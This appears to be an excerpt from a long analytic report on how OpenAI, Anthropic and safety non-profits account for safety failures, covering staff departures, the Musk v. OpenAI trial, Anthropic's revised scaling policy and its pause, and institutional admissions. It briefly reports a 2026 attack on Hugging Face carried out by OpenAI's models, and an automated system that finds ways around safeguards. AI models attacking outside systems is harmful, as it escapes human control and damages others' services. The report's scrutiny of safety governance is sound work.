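| The departures show that OpenAI had abandoned safety work | Salib's reasoning about why such people would leave | No, though the argument is his own |

In that last argument, Salib said OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI, because it had the best models to study and plenty of money, and its staff would be well placed to raise the alarm. He concluded that people who sincerely believed in the danger would leave only if the company had clearly given up on safety.

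That is too strong. A researcher might also leave because he had fallen out with his managers or thought a competitor would support the same work better, and Leike did later join Anthropic. Salib also counted Sutskever's departure as a warning, although Sutskever had just said he was confident in the company. OpenAI's exit contracts made that statement hard to interpret, but they don't show that he left in protest.

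Salib considered whether people inside OpenAI had come to disagree about how risky AGI was, but not whether they agreed about the risk and disagreed about how to reduce it, which is roughly how Altman saw it. He also overstated the compute pledge by leaving out the words "secured to date", and the senators later did the same.

### Were the safety staff mistaken?

Salib considered whether the departing staff might be wrong, but rejected the idea. If OpenAI had already worked out how to make very capable AI safe, or had learned that it would never build anything dangerous enough to matter, Leike and Sutskever would have been the heads of an obsolete department, trying to stay relevant. Salib rejected this because both men could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. Leike had helped to invent the training method behind chatbots, and Sutskever had co-created GPT-2.

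This is a good reply to the charge of self-interest, but sincere experts can still be wrong. Goldman cited sceptics about AI risk, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. If LeCun was right, OpenAI lost little by closing the team, and the managers who refused the team chips were using them sensibly. But LeCun worked for a competitor that also wanted to release its models widely, so he was no more neutral than Leike.

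His view is an awkward defence for OpenAI's leaders, however, because they had said the opposite in public. Salib argued that a company which had recently called its work an existential threat would be irresponsible to disband such a team, no matter how much it had learned in ten months. Taken literally, Salib's argument would rule out changing course even on decisive evidence, but OpenAI published no such evidence when it closed the team. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models makes worries about controlling AI harder to dismiss, though condemning a 2024 decision on that ground alone would be outcome bias.

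### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two non-profit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a much longer criticism called the OpenAI Files. They compiled it from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, according to Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. The press had already published much of the material. The watchdogs called the report the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

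A collection like this can show that people in different jobs made similar complaints over several years, which a single resignation letter cannot show. It can also make the evidence look larger than it is. Leike's remark about "shiny products" is one man's judgement, but it appears in his own thread, in Salib's article and in Nolan's article about the Files.

Some of the reporting that Nolan cites did add evidence. The journalist Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. Hao also quoted Sutskever as saying that Altman should not have "the finger on the button". Both had kept these doubts out of their public statements. Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting"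 and "psychological abuse". The Amodeis now run a direct competitor, and their remark concerns how Altman treated people, so it provides little evidence about any particular safety decision.

The two watchdogs were also campaigning for changes to OpenAI's governance while it was restructuring its business, and they wrote that the company could one day meet the standards they set. Critics in this position depend on people who are willing to complain. Contented staff seldom write open letters, and a critic who publicly doubts one former employee's story may discourage others from coming forward. Nothing in Nolan's article suggests that the watchdogs distorted what they collected, but readers can't tell from a collection of complaints how common those complaints were.

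### What Musk's lawsuit brought out, and what the judge kept out

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard three weeks of testimony and argument.

The lawyers obtained private texts, emails and a journal that Brockman had kept, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Brockman had written in the journal that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. Official retrospectives had included no similar evidence, and they rarely mention money as a reason for decisions.

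The trial also produced statements from people who had left quietly. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". His friendly farewell in May 2024 gave no hint of this. Exit contracts generally can't excuse a witness from answering, so testimony can sometimes reveal what a non-disparagement clause has kept private.

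A court also refuses to hear a great deal that everyone else reads. American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof of what it asserts, because the other side can't cross-examine its author. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers kept out an example of each kind of account:

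- OpenAI's press release on the WilmerHale review. Its witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently.
- A former OpenAI executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 on why he had left. The order doesn't name him, but the date and description fit Leike's thread.
- A Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal and return.

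She did allow testimony about an article in The Economist by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who had voted to fire Altman. Lawyers had been able to question Toner and McCauley about it.

Readers outside a courtroom needn't be so strict. Leike's thread is good evidence of what he thought, or wanted people to think he thought, on the day he wrote it. But a reader can't ask him how much compute he had requested or who turned him down. The same objection applies to the WilmerHale summary, because none of the interviews behind it were published.

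### The limits on Stuart Russell's evidence

Musk's only expert on the technology itself was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long worked on AI safety. He wanted to offer four opinions, and Gonzalez Rogers allowed three of them: that AI is powerful, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic.

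The judge's reason was narrower than the headlines suggested, and she made no finding about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. At a hearing in March, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, Local News Matters reported. That compounds to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that the estimate might make jurors fear for their own families. Musk's side replied that Russell had only cited industry leaders' estimates, and confirmed that he did not adopt them. The judge then ruled that an expert can't simply pass on other people's untested figures, and that the risk of unfair prejudice far outweighed what the figures could prove.

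Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. "We all could die because of AI," he said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted that there were risks, but told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

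She also saw an irony in Musk's position, since he feared AI and yet "is creating a company that is in the exact same space". The Associated Press reported the quote this way in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), printed in the Jamaica Gleaner. NTD quotes her as saying that he "is eviscerating" such a company, which changes her point entirely, and gets her surname wrong in its first sentence. Another broadcaster also has "creating", so NTD probably misheard. Most people know the trial only through reports like these, written quickly from notes, and they need the official transcript when a single word matters.

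Russell testified on 4 May about dangers such as discrimination, lost jobs and emotional attachment to chatbots, and said that whichever company built AGI first would have a very big advantage. He saw a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). His testimony supports the view that commercial pressure can distort safety decisions, but it can't show that OpenAI gave in to that pressure, because he had not assessed the company's own safety policies.

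### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Of the witnesses, Campbell, who left soon after Brundage in 2024, spoke most directly about the decline of safety teams. She said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. After the board crisis, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When OpenAI closed her AGI Readiness team, it offered the members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue the work. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

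Much of this repeats her leaving post in more detail. SarkariForms, a website that reposted Business Insider's report, adds that about half her team left the company instead of taking another job there. That is a poor result for a company that says it is spreading expertise around, though half of a small team may be only a few people.

According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Campbell said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband both her team and the Superalignment team. But OpenAI had already closed the Superalignment team in May that year. Either Campbell confused the dates or the reporter merged two events. The mistake doesn't affect her main point, but someone who relied on this article alone would get the order of events wrong.

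Campbell had also signed the staff letter of November 2023 that demanded Altman's return. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She had become a critic by 2026, so hindsight may have influenced her explanation. But Sutskever also said he backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. The letter therefore seems weaker evidence of trust in Altman than it did at the time.

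In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked her whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of compute, like the compute OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That may have been true of her team, which studied policy questions such as the concentration of power, but the Superalignment team's plan depended on compute.

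She also conceded that xAI, Musk's AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider at length. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and the rest of her testimony is easier to believe because she said something so unhelpful to their side.

### Did OpenAI skip safety reviews?

The most serious safety evidence concerned an internal board that reviews OpenAI's models before release. In a deposition (questioning under oath before a trial), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass this board. His statement was incorrect. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. McCauley testified that Altman had misled people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed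 a safety review. Murati and McCauley were probably describing the same episode. If so, Murati is a much better witness because Altman was speaking to her.

Murati now runs a competing AI company and was recalling a conversation from more than two years earlier. Her "no" was also a judgement about what Altman was thinking. He might have misunderstood his lawyers or taken an offhand answer as permission. Any messages between him and the legal department would help show whether he did.

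McCauley's deposition also covered the release of GPT-4 in India, and the lawyers asked an expert witness about Microsoft testing the model before OpenAI had reviewed it, SarkariForms reports. This question should be easier to resolve than the argument over Altman's honesty, because it depends mainly on when people in India first used the model and when the review board approved it.

Toner said the old board fired Altman in response to "a pattern of behavior" that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that the directors were not mainly worried about the safety of ChatGPT. Her evidence complicates the popular story that they fired him over safety. She agreed with WilmerHale that product safety was not the main cause, and described the complaint about candour that OpenAI's summary of the firm's review had left out. Her account also counts against Salib's version of the board's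 statement.

The two subjects are hard to separate, though. If a chief executive gives a false account of a safety review, he has been dishonest about safety, whether or not the model is dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side called as an expert on non-profits, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard rightly avoids outcome bias. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's version of events was true, and he had no role in establishing whether it was.

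Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings". When Molo listed the former colleagues who had accused him of lying, he said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. The answers KTVU reported from that exchange are about his character and don't include his account of what the lawyers had said about the safety board. That account would have been far more useful for deciding whether to believe him or Murati.

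Zico Kolter (whom KTVU calls Jeremy), an AI safety researcher and a director of OpenAI, testified for OpenAI's side that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. He said about 200 people there worked on safety. That figure doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's much lower estimate, because it includes people who build safeguards for current products. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he was not a director during the disputed safety review or the Superalignment team's struggle for compute.

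### Did safety require the money?

According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman's main defence of OpenAI's direction was that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. Molo suggested donations instead, noting that Stanford had recently raised more than $3 billion in a year. The comparison probably helps Altman, since a young AI company doesn't have Stanford's alumni donors, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023 alone.

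Microsoft's lawyer asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI couldn't pursue for lack of money. Schizer replied only that the non-profit, whose stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, could have had more. The Superalignment team might have been a better answer. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI's managers refused that team chips the company already had, so its trouble was how they divided resources, not how much they had raised. Altman may be correct that safe AI needs enormous sums, but raising them doesn't ensure that safety researchers get a share.

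He also testified that Microsoft could commercialise AGI only as far as OpenAI did. If OpenAI held back research for safety reasons, Microsoft wouldn't get it. This protects against one investor, but only if OpenAI's leaders are willing to hold something back, which the departing staff doubted.

### Who chose the evidence?

Musk was a poor advocate for OpenAI's safety staff. He owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the company's restructuring. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked about the company's safety protocols, Musk answered that it couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. By that argument,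 xAI can't be safe either. When asked about a "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk asked why it would be a card.

OpenAI also used a witness to question Musk's record. Joshua Achiam testified that when Musk left in 2018, he told staff he would pursue AGI elsewhere and seemed to want to build it very fast. Achiam said he told Musk this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam also acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. Brockman's was worth about $30 billion. Stakes of this size give both men a strong reason to defend the company. The figures became public because a lawyer could insist on an answer.

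None of this makes the testimony false. Musk's motives don't affect whether Altman misinformed Murati, who testified under penalty of perjury. They matter more in explaining what the jury never heard. Each side called the witnesses it expected to help its case and paid its own experts, at $5,000 an hour for Russell and $1,500 for Schizer. Lawyers asked about safety when it helped show that Altman was dishonest or that profit had displaced the mission. Neither of Musk's claims required them to examine the quarterly compute budgets that could settle the argument over the 20 percent pledge.

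### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the time limits were two to three years and that he sued four years after his last contribution. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely", as quoted in Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

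The jurors had to settle the time limit for suing first, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. They also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had behaved too badly himself to deserve a remedy, as OpenAI argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. "Not liable" describes the result accurately, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the company did nothing wrong.

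The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Murati or Altman is right about the safety board, whether Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before OpenAI had reviewed it, or whether closing the safety teams harmed OpenAI's mission, as Campbell believed. Neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite the verdict as a ruling on her testimony.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal and complained that the judge had "simply used the jury as a fig leaf". He would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court considered whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity, which is a different question from whether its safety decisions were sound.

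## Do organisations founded for safety report their mistakes differently?

Musk's lawsuit produced more evidence about OpenAI, but it couldn't show whether other organisations leave out the same things. Anthropic is the closest comparison. It sells similar products to similar customers, but its founders left OpenAI over safety and hired many people who shared their concern. Non-profit safety organisations have few or no products to protect. If a safety mission makes an organisation more candid, this should show in what these groups publish about their own failures.

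### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-3 in detail but left most of the definition of ASL-4 and above for later.

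In the first version, Anthropic also wrote that if the safeguards weren't ready, following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both. Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Williams and Freund compared it with the earlier versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They found that Anthropic had kept every safeguard it already had in place. But it no longer committed to making its security strong enough, on its own, to stop a hostile state from stealing its models. Instead, it recommended that level of security for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards that it could relax if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker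 ones that it strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. It has since made smaller revisions, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

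### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic published its official retrospective, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), on the same day as the new policy. It reviewed four hopes the company had in 2023. Two had largely come true, as the policy pushed Anthropic to build better safeguards and other companies adopted similar frameworks. The other two had not. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade outsiders that the danger was real, and that governments would help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company.

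Anthropic credited the successes to its policy and put much of the blame for the failures on its surroundings: an "anti-regulatory political climate", an immature science of testing models, and safeguards that no company could manage alone. Managers do much the same when they explain good and bad years in letters to shareholders. The explanation may still be true. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible". Its example from biology is also persuasive. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could have helped, but more powerful models were available before they finished.

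Anthropic did admit one error of its own, saying the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It also said it had rejected the option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that complying would be easy.

The post never uses the word "pause". It says that Anthropic was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", but not that it had withdrawn a promise to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* put the dropped pledge in its first sentence. Anthropic wasn't keeping the change secret. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks that Futurism quotes. Kaplan was blunter about competition in that interview than the company was in its post. He also said he didn't think Anthropic was making a U-turn.

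### What the leader of the rewrite added

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, published a much longer account that day and said the views were his own. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took "significant responsibility" for the change. No executive takes responsibility by name in OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o or GPT-2. But Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, so he was answering for the decision to change the policy and not for the company's original promise, although he had helped METR develop the general idea in 2023. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which gives him more reason than most employees to defend the company.

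Anthropic listed the political climate among its three main reasons for changing the policy. Karnofsky wrote instead that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and had not prompted the change, which was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. His explanation puts more of the blame on the people who designed the policy, including himself.

The most serious flaw Karnofsky described was that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would badly harm the company for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but a company has a reason not to find danger if reporting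 it would harm the company. Anthropic's post contains nothing as damaging.

Karnofsky also worried that the policy had led staff to neglect duller kinds of security that protect against many threats, because they had concentrated on preventing theft of the models. Staff had not agreed on what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic had settled that question in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It amended a footnote to exclude such insiders from the standard, and described the change as "a minor revision" in its change log.

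Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version of its policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. People who joined or supported Anthropic in the policy's first year had therefore read a much firmer promise than the one Karnofsky described.

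### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz argued that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. Much of his evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Habryka said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an old public exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it.

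Drake Thomas, a current employee, thought this exchange was a bad example because Hubinger had been describing the rules, not how permanent they were. But he accepted the wider complaint, writing that the company's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they were. He said this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those who had acted poorly. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

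Habryka exempted Karnofsky from his complaint, saying Karnofsky had been clear and consistent all along. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* doubted this, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report titled *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

Anthropic may still have been right to drop the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought abandoning it was right, but he thought people who break promises should answer for it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was always small. They still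 criticised the new policy because Anthropic largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

The timing of the change is harder to defend than the decision to make it. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, and Thomas recalled that many staff could see early discussion of something similar that January. In May 2025 the newsletter Obsolete criticised Anthropic for dropping an earlier commitment to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson objected to the suggestion that the company could update its policy "at any time" and pointed to a formal process that ended with the board. The spokesperson's description was accurate, and the rewrite did take a year. But throughout that year outsiders debated the policy without knowing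 that the person advising on it wanted to remove its central promise. The official post gives no date for when the doubts began.

Anthropic has been more exact about small failures. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of how well models work autonomously without updating the policy to match.
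- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Companies rarely publish lists like this, and a critic would have struggled to find most of the items. But Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies should be more flexible. It addressed the late testing partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The third item matters most, because a test that understates a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe.

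### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about danger once honesty no longer forced it to stop. An early test came on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met the threshold for AI research, at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

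This is close to the line at which, in Karnofsky's view, the old policy would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. The company declared it early, nine days before its shares began trading, when bad news was especially unwelcome, which supports his prediction. But American securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose known risks in a prospectus, so the law may explain the disclosure as much as the new policy does. The event also supports the critics, because Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before it might have had to keep it. Even under the old wording, though, the company could have argued that no existing model had crossed the line.

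Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for AI legislation. The essay partly answers Williams and Freund, who had complained that a company which believed only regulation could solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

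In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay releases, or both. Holding back releases is the less demanding of the two, because the company can still train more capable models and use them internally. Mowshowitz had said in the spring that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would publicly admit he was wrong. It is too soon to tell whether this pause will meet those conditions.

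Anthropic now also publishes the results of its safety goals. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports finishing, nearly three months early, an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards. It had set a demanding standard, that the system match everything found by all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic itself judged that it had met this goal and an earlier one, to launch several ambitious security research projects, which was easier to meet because the company only had to start them.

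### Mrinank Sharma's and Jacob Coxon's departures

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned about two weeks before the company published version 3.0. In his public letter he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI. He wrote, without giving examples, that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, and that people there faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

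Sharma didn't mention the policy in his letter, and the pressure he described could have concerned many other decisions. He may still have had the dropped promise in mind, because the timing fits and he could easily have known about the change. Thomas recalled that drafts close to the final policy had been widely visible inside Anthropic for at least three months. Sharma included himself in his criticism, which few departing staff at OpenAI did, but he described his own part as vaguely as the company's.

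Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust any competitor to act as responsibly.

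Axios' *Scoop* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He had not yet earned any shares to give up, although some later reports described him as giving up his. Leaving just before a huge share sale still probably cost him a lot of money, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he also had something to lose by criticising that company.

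He is sincere, but he was at Anthropic for only four months and didn't work on alignment, so he may not be well informed about its safety decisions. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would later force it to "cut corners".

That answer helps address the main objection to Coxon's posts. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon was vague, offered no proof and didn't tell people what to do. She wanted emails, examples of ignored warnings and proposals for new laws. But Coxon may have had no leaked email to offer, because he was objecting to a strategy that both companies pursue openly, not alleging a cover-up. Readers can judge that strategy without secret documents. Forlini's complaint is stronger against his description of what staff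 privately believe, which outsiders couldn't check until other staff spoke.

Coxon did suggest a possible remedy. In a later post in the same thread, quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he said that the solution might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also thought that no private company should make such decisions alone. He didn't explain who would impose a ban, how long it would last or how anyone would enforce it in other countries, so Forlini could fairly say that he offered no plan. Her point about the effect on readers also stands, because millions of people saw his warning but he gave clear instructions only to AI researchers.

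### A concession from inside

Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the day after Coxon resigned. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. According to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

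Hubinger still worked at the company when he replied, but he spoke for himself and the company had not approved his words. Readers therefore need to weigh his reply differently from an official retrospective, a former employee's account or an outsider's criticism.

Hubinger knew the state of Anthropic's alignment research that week, while former staff can describe only the past. He also leads some of that work, so his admission that there was no plan reflected partly on him. Departing staff rarely say anything so unflattering about their own jobs. He had a career at Anthropic to protect, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. By the usual standard for statements against the speaker's own interest, his admission deserves a good deal of trust.

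Hubinger's 10 percent estimate deserves less weight because it is a personal judgement, and TNW notes that many serious researchers put the figure much lower. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey shows that his estimate is less unusual than it sounded, but a survey of opinions can't confirm it.

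A current employee also has reasons to leave things out. Hubinger had to keep working with the people he might criticise. His post named no decision that had made the problem worse, and it defended Anthropic's intentions. If everyone at a company is trying their best on a very hard problem, its lack of a plan sounds like misfortune, and readers may not ask whether it should be training such powerful models without one. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but only Coxon thought it was a reason to leave.

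Others at Anthropic backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones and that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building. Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But he had written the day before that pacing AI development did not mean halting training. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That conclusion looked fair in September but has been harder to defend since the November pause.

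Anthropic's official comment that week was much blander. The company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The same split appeared in February, when the company's post left out the word "pause" while Karnofsky and Thomas discussed the broken promise at length. Anthropic's official retrospectives are thus more like OpenAI's than its reputation suggests. The main difference is that Anthropic's current staff publicly discuss much of what the official posts leave out.

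OpenAI staff do some of this too. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and two of its safety staff wrote that AI companies should slow down. But they were talking about the future of AI, whereas Karnofsky and Thomas explained what had gone wrong with a particular decision and accepted some of the blame. No current OpenAI employee has publicly done that for the Superalignment team.

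Personal posts are hard to use for holding a company to its word. Anthropic gains a reputation for openness from them, but it can always reply that the views were not its own. Hubinger's earlier defence of the pause promise was also a personal post, so it did not bind the company when the policy changed.

### Non-profits with less to sell

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, made one of the field's plainest admissions of failure in its *2020 Updates and Strategy*. It wrote that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, so governments would have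 to stop the most dangerous AI development.

A company could hardly write that about its main product, but MIRI's donors may think better of an organisation that abandons a failing project. Outsiders also couldn't tell from the admission whether the ideas were bad, the researchers had been badly managed or the problem was too hard, because MIRI had kept most of this research secret, partly for fear of helping people build dangerous AI.

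Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, wrote about its management in October 2021. She described secrecy even between colleagues, fear about how soon AI might arrive, and a belief that the fate of the world might depend on a few people. She thought these pressures had contributed to her mental health crisis in 2017. None of this appears in MIRI's strategy updates. But Taylor left when the new research was just beginning, so her essay can't explain why it failed three years later.

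The replies appeared beneath her essay on LessWrong. Some people who had worked at or near MIRI recognised what she described, and others disputed it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, argued that she had left out the influence of a circle of friends outside the institute. He later added a note that the man at the centre of that circle disagreed with his account. Readers could see claims corrected within days, which seldom happens after a resignation from a company. But many participants were one another's friends, former colleagues or rivals, and no outsider had interviewed them separately.

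Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival, closed in April 2024. In the institute's final report, the philosopher Anders Sandberg blamed much of the closure on the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. As an example of the bureaucracy, he described a small grant that took 308 emails to make available after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also admitted that the institute had put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty.

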